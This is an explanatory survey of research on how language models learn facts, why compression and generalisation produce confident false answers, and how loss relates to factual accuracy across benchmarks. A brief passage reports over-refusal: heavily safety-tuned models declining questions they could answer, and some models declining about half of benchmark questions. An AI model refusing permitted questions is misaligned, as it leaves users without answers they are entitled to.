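Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Probing Across Time*, tracked when a single model learns grammar, facts and common sense, which training separate models on different amounts of text doesn't show. They retrained RoBERTa on 46 billion tokens and saved about 62 checkpoints, which are copies of the model at different points in training. On one set of grammar tests, 97% of the improvement came in the first 20% of training. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of training to reach 97% of its best score. These percentages are relative to the model's own best results, so they show the order of learning, not how much the model finally knew.

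In a pilot run, Liu and colleagues saw the loss begin to level off after 50,000 steps, 5% of the full million. Some factual scores kept rising long afterwards. A model can therefore learn many facts while its loss barely falls, because each fact changes the average loss so little.

They also found that the variety of training text mattered more than the amount. Tripling the Wikipedia text from 4 to 12 gigabytes made little difference, even on facts taken from Wikipedia, while adding news and stories improved every kind of score. Zhang and colleagues' 30-billion-word model was also trained on news and web pages, unlike their smaller ones, so some of its advantage on facts may come from the wider range of text.

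### A run with invented people

With real text, it is hard to tell whether a model is recalling a fact or guessing well. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, avoided this problem by training small next-token models, usually with 44 million parameters, on biographies of invented people. Each person had a unique name and six randomly chosen attributes (birth date, birthplace, university, subject studied, employer and current city), so the name gave no clue to the attributes.

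Each biography gave the attributes in random order, in varied sentences. The tests used wordings that had never appeared in training for that person, so memorising whole sentences wouldn't help. The standard run had 64,000 people and 16,000 steps of 128 biographies each, or about 32 biographies per person.

Zucchet and colleagues measured the loss on the attributes alone. A model that had learned the possible values but nothing about individuals would have an average loss of about 6.8 nats per attribute, as if it were choosing among nearly 900 equally likely answers. During training, the loss quickly fell to this level, stayed there for a time, and then fell again as the model began to recall individuals' attributes.

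The table shows what these stages mean for a birthplace. It uses the 800 cities and 32,000 tokens from the earlier example, which are also the numbers in the experiment.

| Stage | What the model puts after "was born in" | Probability of the right city | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | any token | 0.003% | 10.4 |
| End of the first phase, and throughout the plateau | one of 800 cities | 0.125% | 6.7 |
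| Partway through learning the person | the right city half the time | 50% | 0.7 |
| Full recall | the right city | 100% | 0 |

The plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people, which suggests the model has to see several biographies of the same person before it can learn that the attributes belong to them. The three phases also appeared in models of up to 400 million parameters and in a recurrent network.

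The network changes during the plateau, even though the loss hardly does. To connect a city with a name, the network has to draw on the name when it predicts the city, and it does this through attention, the mechanism that carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. Until it learns to do this, the corrections for a wrong city go mostly to parts of the sentence that don't identify the person.

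Zucchet and colleagues tested this explanation by saving one model's attention patterns at several points in training and imposing them on a second model trained from scratch. The second model had no plateau when given patterns saved after the first model's plateau. Patterns from steps 500 and 1,000 were worse than those of an untrained network. At that stage, the first model attended mainly to words such as "born in", which indicate the type of answer, and little to the name. The model therefore learns the general pattern first, and this slows its learning of facts for a while.

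### Confident errors about strangers

The plateau is the worst period for false statements about people in the training data. But the model's probabilities are reasonable then, because it spreads them over all the possible cities.

Zucchet and colleagues also tested the models on 16,000 people who never appeared in training. Shortly after the plateau, as the models began to recall facts about people in the training data, they also began to give high probabilities to wrong answers about the new people. This raised their loss on the new people above that of a model with no knowledge of individuals.

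The likely reason is that the network treats an unfamiliar name as similar to familiar ones and retrieves information about those people, though Zucchet and colleagues leave open which people influence the answer. The models were less confident about unfamiliar people than about those they had learned, so their probabilities still gave some indication that an answer might be wrong.

This seems to conflict with the evidence that base models are well calibrated. But training with log loss corrects overconfidence only on the training text, and the standard run kept showing the model the same 64,000 people. Real training text keeps introducing new names, and a confident wrong guess about each one would raise the loss. Zucchet and colleagues report that gradually adding people during training didn't significantly change the result, so the fixed set of people may not fully explain the result. Their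 models were tiny, and they call this part of the work preliminary.

### Facts fade between mentions

In a real corpus, billions of tokens of other text may separate two mentions of a person. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, measured how a model's knowledge of a fact changes between mentions. They resumed pretraining from checkpoints of the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo, an open model, and inserted 120 invented passages into the data, including one about the fortieth government of Mars. Some passages appeared once, and others appeared ten times, in identical or reworded form, with 100 steps between appearances. At every step, they recorded the probability the model gave to the facts in the passages.

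Each appearance of a fact immediately raised the probability the model assigned to it, which then fell as the model trained on other text. When the fact was repeated, the gains accumulated because each new appearance came before the previous gain had completely faded. Identical copies raised the probability more than reworded ones, but their gains faded faster, and the two ended at similar levels.

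In the 7-billion-parameter model, the gain faded by 14 to 26 percentage points of its original size with each tenfold increase in the number of steps since the last appearance. At 20 points, 40% of the gain would remain after 1,000 steps, or about 4 billion tokens.

Chang and colleagues extended these curves to zero and estimated that the gain would disappear after between 70 billion and just over a trillion tokens, depending on the checkpoint and the test. They propose that a model can never learn a fact whose mentions are further apart than such a limit, however long the model trains. If the limit were 230 billion tokens, one of their estimates, a fact would need six or seven evenly spaced mentions in a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens.

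Fading is well supported, but the limit is much less certain. The researchers followed the models for only about 6 billion tokens after the last insertion, and the decline could slow before reaching zero. They also note that the limit probably varies between kinds of facts, and they didn't check what the models would write.

### Does more training close the gap?

Models learn the most common facts soon after they become fluent. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) followed OLMo through its checkpoints and found that the model could recall many common facts early in pretraining. The probability of a correct answer rose roughly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, and this relationship became stronger as training continued.

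Zucchet and colleagues saw the same divide when they trained a model on biographies of 128,000 people, including 8,000 "celebrities" who appeared eight times as often as the rest. By the end, the model answered confidently and correctly about the celebrities, who had about 89 biographies each. Its accuracy was around 50% on everyone else, who had about 11 each. Further training on these less common people raised that accuracy to nearly 70%.

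Further training on entirely new people made the model lose much of what it had learned about the original population within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new people. Mixing old biographies back in only partly prevented the loss. A model can therefore learn a fact and later get it wrong. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) tracks small and medium-sized models trained on about 5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. Because a model may answer correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, the paper relates recall to the number of times a model has seen a fact and does not identify a single moment when the model learned it.

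When a fact appears in training matters too. *LMEnt* (2025), a set of tools for tracing knowledge back to training data, also found that models recall frequent facts better, and reports that they acquired the most facts in the last interval of training. This could be because facts that appear late have had less time to fade. The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the parameters, was also lowest then, so later text would have disturbed those facts less.

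More training doesn't seem to make a model better at learning each new fact. Chang and colleagues found that a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens gained no more from a new passage than one trained on about 170 billion. Model size did matter, since the 7-billion-parameter model gained more than the 1-billion-parameter one. They suggest that large corpora help mainly because more facts appear in them often enough for the gains to accumulate. Their earliest checkpoint was already well past the start of training, so this doesn't contradict the slow start to fact learning that Zucchet and colleagues observed.

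### Does the order explain errors in large models?

None of these studies followed a model as large as those behind today's leading chatbots. But 100 million words, which were enough to learn most of the grammar in the RoBERTa tests, are only about 0.01% of a corpus of 1.5 trillion tokens. A model trained on such a corpus becomes fluent almost immediately and has the rest of training to learn facts. The order of learning is therefore a poor explanation for why a finished large model gets a famous person's birthplace wrong.

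The model may never get past the plateau for a person mentioned only once. It would be able to write the sentence about that person but not to complete it correctly. These are the same facts that Kalai and colleagues identified by counting those that appear exactly once. The order of learning explains why the errors here are so well written, but it isn't a separate cause of them.

Longer training may make these guesses more convincing. In the synthetic biographies, names were unrelated to birthplaces, but a model trained on real text can learn that someone called Edith Marlow was probably born in an English-speaking country. If that narrowed the choice from 800 cities to 40 equally likely ones, the loss would fall from 6.7 to 3.7 nats. The model would still name the wrong city 39 times in 40, but a reader would find the answer easier to believe.

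## Are false statements the price of generalising from compressed knowledge?

A model that completes "Edith Marlow was born in" with a likely English town has a general pattern but not the particular fact. One popular account of hallucination blames compression for this. The argument has four steps:

1. A model has room for far less information than its training text contains.
2. To predict that text well, it has to keep the regularities and drop many of the details.
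3. When a user asks for a dropped detail, the model rebuilds one from the regularities.
4. The rebuilt detail is fluent, because the regularities cover how people write, but it may be false.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument famous in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) with a story about a photocopier. A German construction company copied a floor plan with rooms of 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, and the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine had stored one image for labels that looked alike and printed it three times. Blurred labels would have alerted the staff to the problem, but these were sharp. Chiang compares a chatbot to a copy of the web that has discarded 99% of the information and presents its approximations as grammatical sentences.

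### Prediction as compression

The link between prediction and compression is exact. A method called arithmetic coding uses a model's next-token probabilities to compress a text without loss. It divides the numbers from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible first token, each as wide as that token's probability. It then divides the actual first token's segment in the same way for the second token, and so on. Any number in the final segment identifies the whole text, and a text with probability q takes about −log₂ q bits to store. In "born in Leeds", the three tokens had probabilities of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.02, so they take up about 1.0, 0.3 and 5.6 bits.

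A model's log loss on a text is, up to a change of units, the number of bits needed to encode the text using the model's predictions. Training on log loss is therefore training for maximum compression, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) point out in *Language Modeling Is Compression*. Llama 2, with 7 billion parameters, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its size, while the common program gzip reduced it to 32.3%. But unpacking the file requires the model, and including the model's size brought the total to 1,408.9% of the original. A model this large therefore saves space only on a much larger body of text.

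This procedure introduces no errors, because the stored code supplies whatever the model failed to predict. A chatbot has the model but not the code, so sampling from it is equivalent to running the decoder on random bits. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, the code for Edith Marlow's birthday is about 8.5 bits long, and the chatbot in effect replaces those bits with random ones. The code is almost zero bits long if the model has learned the date, and nearly any random bits will then produce the right answer.

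### How much can a model store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured capacity with invented biographies. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and pronoun, and specifying one combination takes 47.6 bits. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters and calculated the number of bits stored by subtracting each model's total loss on the names and attributes alone from the loss that blind guessing would give. After 1,000 exposures to each fact, the best models held about 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. After 100 exposures, the best models held about 1 bit per parameter.

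In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used random strings instead, which have no pattern to learn. Each string had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, and so contained 704 bits. To measure how much a model had memorised, they subtracted the strings' code length under the trained model from the total information in the data. The amount memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

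The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same general method with another family of transformers, the usual type of network for language models, and got 0.78 bits.

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) counted every parameter and measured between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per parameter on their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result. They also found that the number of facts a one-layer network can memorise grows exponentially with its width. This seems to contradict that result, but each person or thing in their data had its own token, and in the largest experiment the table of token vectors made up 99% of the parameters. Their largest dataset had only 49,920 facts.

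At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits. Dividing by 47.6 gives 294 million biographies, if the model stored nothing else and the names took up no room. The same sum gives very different answers under other conditions:

| Training data | Bits per parameter | Biographies in a 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | 3.6 | 529 million |
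| Biographies, 1,000 exposures | 2 | 294 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures | 1 | 147 million |
| Biographies, 100 exposures, mixed with junk text | 0.05 | 7 million |

In the last row, seven of every eight training tokens come from text with no useful facts. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, this mix cut stored knowledge by a factor of 20. Putting a marker, similar to a website's name, in front of the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. All of the rows are extrapolated from models far smaller than 7 billion parameters.

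### Does a shortage of room explain the missing facts?

The first step of the argument holds for text as a whole. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store one bit for every 520 tokens of training text, but the three tokens of "born in Leeds" need 7 bits.

The step is less certain for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The estimate is rough, but it suggests that a model of moderate size has enough room for well-documented facts.

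A model also has to store everything else that helps it predict text. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) argues that the most efficient compressor with limited room would first store grammar, then common knowledge, then rarer facts. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) states that the information a model holds about random facts cannot exceed its total information minus the information it holds about structure.

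In tests of working models, larger ones recall more obscure facts. For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 questions, at seven levels of obscurity, whose answers could not be worked out by reasoning. An institution's founding year, for example, takes about 9 bits to store even if the model can narrow it down to the last five centuries. Across 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size, which accounted for 91% of the variation. Newer models reason much better than older ones of the same size, but they did no better on these questions.

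But larger models also learn more from each mention of a fact, so this pattern doesn't isolate the effect of storage capacity. Li reports that, for a researcher with 10 to 50 citations, even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can't reliably name the person's field and one genuine work, collaborator or affiliation. At 2 bits per parameter, that model could hold 67 billion of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, or several for every person alive. It has plenty of other things to store, but it seems more likely to fail here because the facts were mentioned too rarely than because it lacked room. Many of these details may never have entered the model, so it can be wrong to describe them as "dropped".

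### Inventing details and writing new truths

For years Li asked new models about Hackergame, an annual hacking contest at a Chinese university. In May 2024, GPT-4o recognised the contest but invented the names of its challenges. In February 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed nineteen real challenges from the 2023 contest. GPT-4o's answer fits the third step of the compression argument, since the model had learned what a hacking contest is like and made up the details.

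Models' invented answers are partly systematic. Li found that models sharing weights tend to give the same wrong answers about rare facts, often enough to distinguish them from models trained separately. We would expect this if stored regularities produced the answers.

The same process also produces correct sentences that no one has written before. If a user tells a chatbot that Carla lives in Oslo and asks which country she lives in, it can answer "Carla lives in Norway" without having seen that sentence. The regularities determine this answer, while they only narrow down Edith Marlow's birthplace. The network computes next-token probabilities the same way in both cases, so a developer can't simply remove the part that produces made-up answers.

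Chiang argues that the best way to compress a file of a million sums would be to store the rules for calculating them, which would also solve sums that aren't in the file. He doubted that GPT-3 had learned such rules, because it got only about 10% of sums with five-digit numbers right.

Some evidence suggests that compression pushes a model to generalise. When Morris and colleagues trained small models on real text, the loss on unseen text started to fall only once the training data exceeded the models' capacity. One theory they mention is that a model without room for every passage has to share information between passages. With enough training data, the models reproduced the continuations of training passages no more often than the continuations of unseen passages.

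Repeatedly saving a JPEG degrades it, so Chiang said his analogy would no longer apply if models began to write text as good as the text they learned from. Allen-Zhu and Li had a Llama 2 model write 40 versions of each biography, and models trained on these stored almost as much knowledge per parameter. Because the facts came from the original records, this result shows that a model can usefully reword information but doesn't show that it can recover a missing birthplace.

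### Valid text or the full range?

In a separate line of theory, researchers study whether generalising leads to errors even when nothing limits the learner's memory. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, define a language as a set of valid strings. The learner knows only that its target language is on a list of candidates, which may be infinite. It sees one valid string after another and must eventually produce only new valid strings. They proved that some algorithm can do this for any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

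The algorithm succeeds by choosing strings conservatively. According to the outline in *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024), it finds a chain of candidates that fit all the examples so far, each contained in the one before, and takes its next string from the last candidate it has reached. Eventually that candidate is the true language or a subset of it, so the string is valid, but the algorithm may leave out much of the language.

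Suppose an endless numbered list contains at most one false statement, and a program learns only from true ones. If statement 17 has not appeared, it could be false, or it could be true and not have come up yet. One strategy is to write only statements numbered above n after reading n examples. Once n passes the number of the false statement, the program makes no more errors, but it also never writes the lower-numbered true statements it hasn't seen. A program designed to produce every true statement has to either include or exclude statement 17, and no number of other examples can show which is correct.

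Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved in *On the Limits of Language Generation* that this conflict is general. For most collections of candidate languages, no model in a large class that includes next-token predictors can both avoid all invalid strings and cover all valid ones, even with unlimited training data. Doing both would in effect identify the language, which earlier theorems show is impossible for most collections. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (2024) reports that Charikar and Pabbaraju established a similar trade-off using a slightly different definition of coverage.

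The result rests on strong assumptions. The learner sees only valid strings, with no examples labelled invalid. It also fails if it gives any invalid string a nonzero probability, however small. A language model's usual output layer gives every token some probability, so the model fails this test unless a program cuts off its unlikely tokens. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) relaxes the requirement by allowing errors to continue forever at a limited rate. It proves that learners can handle more collections of languages as the permitted rate rises.

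The theorem still allows a program to stop making errors without losing much coverage. In the numbered list, a program could write every statement except the lowest-numbered one it hasn't seen. It would never omit more than one true statement at a time, and it would make no more errors once it had seen every statement before the false one.

Kalavasis and colleagues prove that a learner can achieve both validity and full coverage for every countable collection if it also sees strings labelled as invalid. They suggest that feedback in post-training could provide such labels.

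A chatbot can be useful without being able to produce every valid sentence. If it never stated a private citizen's birthday, it would leave out many valid sentences, but few users would mind.

### Why does a gap become a claim?

*Do You Remember?* (2026) makes the strongest form of the compression argument. It calls hallucination the filler that decompression puts in place of information lost in compression. On this view, training on human feedback and fact-checking treat only symptoms, and the only remedies are to lose less information or to limit how freely the model fills the gaps.

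Compression explains why a detail is missing, but not why the model asserts a false one. An image decoder has to give every pixel a colour, whereas a chatbot can answer "I don't know". If a base model rarely does so, it is because training with log loss makes it abstain only as often as the writers of its training text do.

A limited store can also record what it contains. An efficient membership list needs about log₂(1/ε) bits per member, where ε is the fraction of non-members wrongly identified as members. An error rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits. Adding these to each 47.6-bit biography would reduce the 7-billion-parameter model's capacity from 294 million people to 258 million. Some false recognition is unavoidable in limited space, but each extra bit per member halves the error rate.

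Models may not need a separate list of the details they have lost, because their probabilities can carry the same information. An even spread over 365 dates indicates that the model has no information about which one is right. Sampling then picks one date, and the output states it with no sign of that uncertainty.

Nakkiran and colleagues found signs of uncertainty in real models by measuring disagreement among sampled answers, and Nguyen and colleagues found them in scores taken before the reply began. Neither signal is perfect, but using either to decide whether the model answers could prevent some false statements.

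A model's assertions can also change while its stored knowledge stays the same. Li found that some heavily safety-tuned models refuse questions they could otherwise answer, which can lower their measured knowledge by tens of percentage points. Those refusals don't show that the models' responses depended on their uncertainty, and refusing this often sacrifices many correct answers to avoid false ones.

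## Does lower language-modelling loss mean fewer factual errors?

Whether a lower loss makes models more factual depends on whether we count refusals as errors or only false answers. A chatbot that refuses questions it could answer gets a low score for knowledge, but it hasn't told anyone anything false. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of what models know about the entities in a database of facts, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable answers to 38.80% of the questions. Llama gave false answers to 30.00% and Gemma to 58.67%, because Llama abstained on about 31% of the questions and Gemma on less than 3%. Of the answers they gave, 44% of Llama's and 60% of Gemma's were wrong.

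Four measures can move apart in this way:

- the log loss on held-out text
- accuracy, the share of all questions a model answers correctly
- the share of its given answers that are wrong
- the rate at which it repeats common misconceptions

Only comparisons between base models can isolate the effect of language-modelling loss on factual errors, because post-training is no longer meant to lower that loss and also changes how often a model abstains. The two models above are almost certainly post-trained, so post-training probably explains the gap between them.

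### Larger base models answer more questions correctly

The clearest evidence that a lower loss helps comes from closed-book tests, in which a model answers from memory. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) reports results for base models of four sizes on two such tests, TriviaQA and NaturalQuestions. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match a reference answer, and the examples are solved questions placed in the prompt.

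| Base model | TriviaQA, no examples | TriviaQA, 64 examples | NaturalQuestions, no examples | NaturalQuestions, 64 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 50.0 | 57.6 | 16.8 | 26.1 |
| 13 billion | 56.6 | 64.0 | 20.1 | 31.9 |
| 33 billion | 65.1 | 70.4 | 24.9 | 36.0 |
| 65 billion | 68.2 | 73.0 | 23.8 | 39.9 |

With 64 examples in the prompt, models with ten times as many parameters score about 16 points higher on TriviaQA and 14 points higher on NaturalQuestions. But on NaturalQuestions, the smallest model with 64 examples beat the largest with none. The examples didn't change the smallest model's parameters, so accuracy also depends on the prompt.

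Meta also tracked the models during training and found that scores on most question-answering and common-sense tests rose steadily and correlated with training perplexity. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plotted the published LLaMA scores on six of these tests against the loss at the same point in training. Most points for all four model sizes fell on the same rising trend, so a small model and a large one with equal loss scored about the same. The exception was the 65-billion-parameter model, which did worse than smaller models at equal losses above 1.8, possibly because of smoothing in the original plots.

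This is good evidence that models with lower loss are more accurate within one family of models. It doesn't show that every way of lowering the loss would improve accuracy, because more parameters and more training improve both at once.

### Scaling laws for facts

Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, trained small models only on facts. Most of the facts came from a table of companies with fields such as founding date and legal representative. Given a company and a field, the model had to predict the value. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn with at least 95% accuracy.

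Capacity grew in a straight line with size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, accurately predicted the capacity of one with 308 million. Capacity also grew with the number of passes through the data:

capacity = C* − α e^(−β × passes)

C* is the limit the model approaches, which it nearly reached after about 1,000 passes through the training data. With fewer than 35 passes, the models could hardly learn any set of facts to 95% accuracy. Extending the line to the roughly 15 billion facts in Wikidata, a public database, suggests that learning them would take a model with a trillion parameters, or about 67 per fact, trained for 100 passes.

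In these runs the training loss came entirely from the values of facts, so a lower loss meant better recall almost by definition. Lu and colleagues warn that the loss on ordinary text can't measure memorisation directly, because many tokens have nothing to do with facts. They also found that learning a fact in both directions, from company to representative and back, took as much capacity as learning two unrelated facts. A model with a low loss on a fact stated in one direction may therefore still answer wrongly when a user asks about it in the other.

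Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, measured recall in working models by asking 38 of them for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automatic system compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with those of real publications, and gave it a score from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, they fitted

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

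where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often it appears in training data), and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation across four model families, and 74% to 94% within each family.

In linear fits, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the score by 0.22 for the Mistral and Llama families, 0.24 for Gemma and 0.37 for Qwen3. The Qwen3 figure is high partly because its smallest model scored close to zero. A tenfold increase in the literature on a topic raised the score by only 0.08, so it took almost three such increases to match a tenfold increase in model size.

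The prompt required a list of ten references with no commentary, so a model that could recall none had little alternative to inventing them. The models were presumably post-trained, since they had to follow such instructions. The study shows that size and frequency predict recall, but it doesn't measure the loss.

### Why larger models did worse on TruthfulQA

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA in 2021 to test a case where lower loss should make answers worse. A model that fits its training text better should also reproduce the popular errors in that text more faithfully. They called this effect inverse scaling.

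The knuckle-cracking example shows how lower loss could come with more factual errors. A small model that has learned only that "harmful" and "harmless" are both possible might give each a probability of 50%, for an expected loss of 0.69 nats. A larger model that has learned that 70% of writers repeat the myth has a loss of 0.61 nats, but it produces the myth 70% of the time instead of 50%. If the program always picks the most probable word, the larger model produces the myth every time.

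The benchmark has 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wrote questions that some people would answer falsely, tested them on the largest GPT-3, and discarded those it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 without testing them on the model.

An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was a true answer. For this reason, whether each answer was informative was also recorded. The human participant gave true answers to 94% of the sampled questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The next table gives the results for GPT-3, a base model, with the last column calculated from the others.

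| GPT-3 size | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The larger models gave fewer true answers mainly because they gave fewer answers that were true but uninformative. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model said that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. The share of true but uninformative answers fell from 22.8% to 2.2%, a larger drop than the overall drop in true answers. When the models gave an informative answer, it was true about one time in five at every size.

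That is still a striking failure, because the same models became more truthful with size when Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question to turn it into plain trivia or common sense. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference, so odd phrasing doesn't explain the errors.

The largest GPT-3 did poorly partly because some of the questions were selected by testing them on it. On the 380 questions that were not tested this way, the average truth score fell from 0.378 for the smallest GPT-3 to 0.258 for the third smallest, then rose to 0.284 for the largest. But the GPT-Neo/J family, which was not used to select questions, also gave fewer true answers as model size increased, from 43.6% at 125 million parameters to 26.8% at 6 billion.

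A prompt that encouraged truthfulness raised the share of true answers from the largest GPT-3 model from 20.4% to 58.1% without changing its parameters. Most of this gain came from evasive answers, since the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%.

### Later scores

The trend soon reversed in several newer model families. In an appendix, Lin and colleagues report that these families improved with size at the largest scales on a multiple-choice version of the benchmark, but very slowly. By simple extrapolation, an InstructGPT model would need 10^20 parameters to reach 48%.

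LLaMA's base models improved much faster on the written-answer version. The share of true answers rose from 33% at 7 billion parameters to 47%, 52% and 57% at the larger sizes. The share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 29% to 53%, so the models weren't becoming more truthful by saying less. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reported lower figures for the same family but a similar rise, from 26.4% true at the smallest size to 45.2% at the largest. But according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 at telling facts from statistically appealing falsehoods.

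So inverse scaling held for particular models and was not a general law. None of these papers isolates the reason for the reversal. Better-filtered training text may have contained fewer myths. Larger models may also have become better at using the trivia questions in the prompt as a cue to answer factually. Some may have seen the questions in training, since *BenchMarker* (2026) detected 47% of TruthfulQA online.

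Post-training has moved the score as much as size has. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that chat training raised truthfulness by about 20 points at 7 and 13 billion parameters, 24 at 30 billion and 14 at 70 billion. The effect depends heavily on the training examples. In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, fine-tuning the largest LLaMA on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT raised its true answers from 45.2% to 76.6%, while fine-tuning on a mixture of human-written examples lowered them to 42.2%. In *More RLHF, More Trust?* (2024), training on human preferences lowered multiple-choice accuracy by 25% on average, mostly in its first stage, when models imitate sample responses. These changes are weak evidence about pretraining loss, because every comparison starts from a base model whose pretraining is already over.

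*HalluLens* (2025) notes that some of the benchmark's reference answers are wrong or out of date. A small classifier could also exploit a pattern in the original multiple-choice version by finding the odd option out, without seeing the questions. Lin and colleagues replaced that version in 2025 with a choice between one true and one false answer.

Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, found that many true answers in the new version can still be identified from surface features. A classifier given only six such features of each answer, including its length and number of negations, identified the true answers with 68.9% accuracy. Without the negation count, accuracy fell to 62.5%. The correct reply to a myth often contains "no" or "not", so a model could score above chance by preferring denials. This undermines the multiple-choice scores more than it undermines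 the original GPT-3 results, which Lin and colleagues obtained by reading full written answers.

### Models with equal loss

Language-modelling loss does not determine factual accuracy. GPT-J and OPT-66B had similar perplexity but differed significantly on a factual test.

Controlled experiments show that models with similar losses can also differ in other abilities. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) trained models of different sizes to the same loss on artificial text, then tested how much a simple classifier could extract from their internal representations. The larger models did better by 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three kinds of text. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small during training. In some groups, models with similar pretraining losses reached different accuracy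 on reasoning problems after fine-tuning, and in others a model with a lower loss did worse. Still, models with lower loss tended to perform better.

Neither experiment tested recall of facts. They do establish that two models can reach the same average loss having learned different things.

### Counting wrong answers and abstentions

Newer benchmarks grade abstentions separately from errors. The designers of SimpleQA proposed a penalty for wrong answers but not for abstentions. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, set that penalty at one point and wrote 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt told models to answer only if they were confident. Their index is

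100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions

so it is positive only if a model gives more correct answers than wrong ones. At the launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that abstained on every question would have come fourth.

Jackson and colleagues also report a "hallucination rate", the share of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly. From this rate and the accuracy, we can estimate the share of wrong answers among all questions for three post-trained models in the table. For Claude 4.1 Opus, we can calculate it from the accuracy and the index. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

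| Post-trained model | Correct | Wrong | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning effort) | 39% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% |

Grok 4 and GPT-5 had the same accuracy, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the fewest wrong answers and had a hallucination rate of 26%, but a larger share of the answers it gave were wrong than for any of the others. The ranking of these models therefore depends on whether we want the most correct answers, the fewest wrong answers or the highest share of given answers that are correct.

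General ability also predicted these results poorly. Llama 3.1 405B scored well on the index although many newer models beat it on other tasks, while gpt-oss-120b did well on a combined measure of ability but badly on the index. Differences in how companies post-train their models may explain much of this. Models can also abstain too often. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4 declined 49.40%.

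### Which errors does the loss predict?

A model can learn many rare facts with little change in its average loss. Suppose a corpus of a trillion tokens states 100 million obscure birthplaces once each, and a model that at first can only guess among 800 cities learns them all. Its loss on each birthplace falls by 6.7 nats, which lowers the average loss by 0.00067 nats. If the average loss was 1.8 nats, that is a reduction of less than 0.05%, although the model's accuracy on questions about those birthplaces would rise from almost nothing to 100%. Another model could achieve a larger reduction without learning any facts, by improving its predictions by 0.01 nats on one token in ten.

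The unpredictability of human writing also makes a model's progress harder to see in its loss. If 1.6 of those 1.8 nats were entropy, a model that halved the remaining 0.2, its excess loss, would still have a total loss of 1.7. Even if we knew the excess loss, we could infer little from it about errors in long texts.

For models of similar design trained on similar data, the loss is therefore a usable predictor of errors about patterns and well-documented facts, including spelling, grammar and much of what TriviaQA covers. Such knowledge recurs often enough to affect the average loss, and models learn it along with everything else that lowers the loss.

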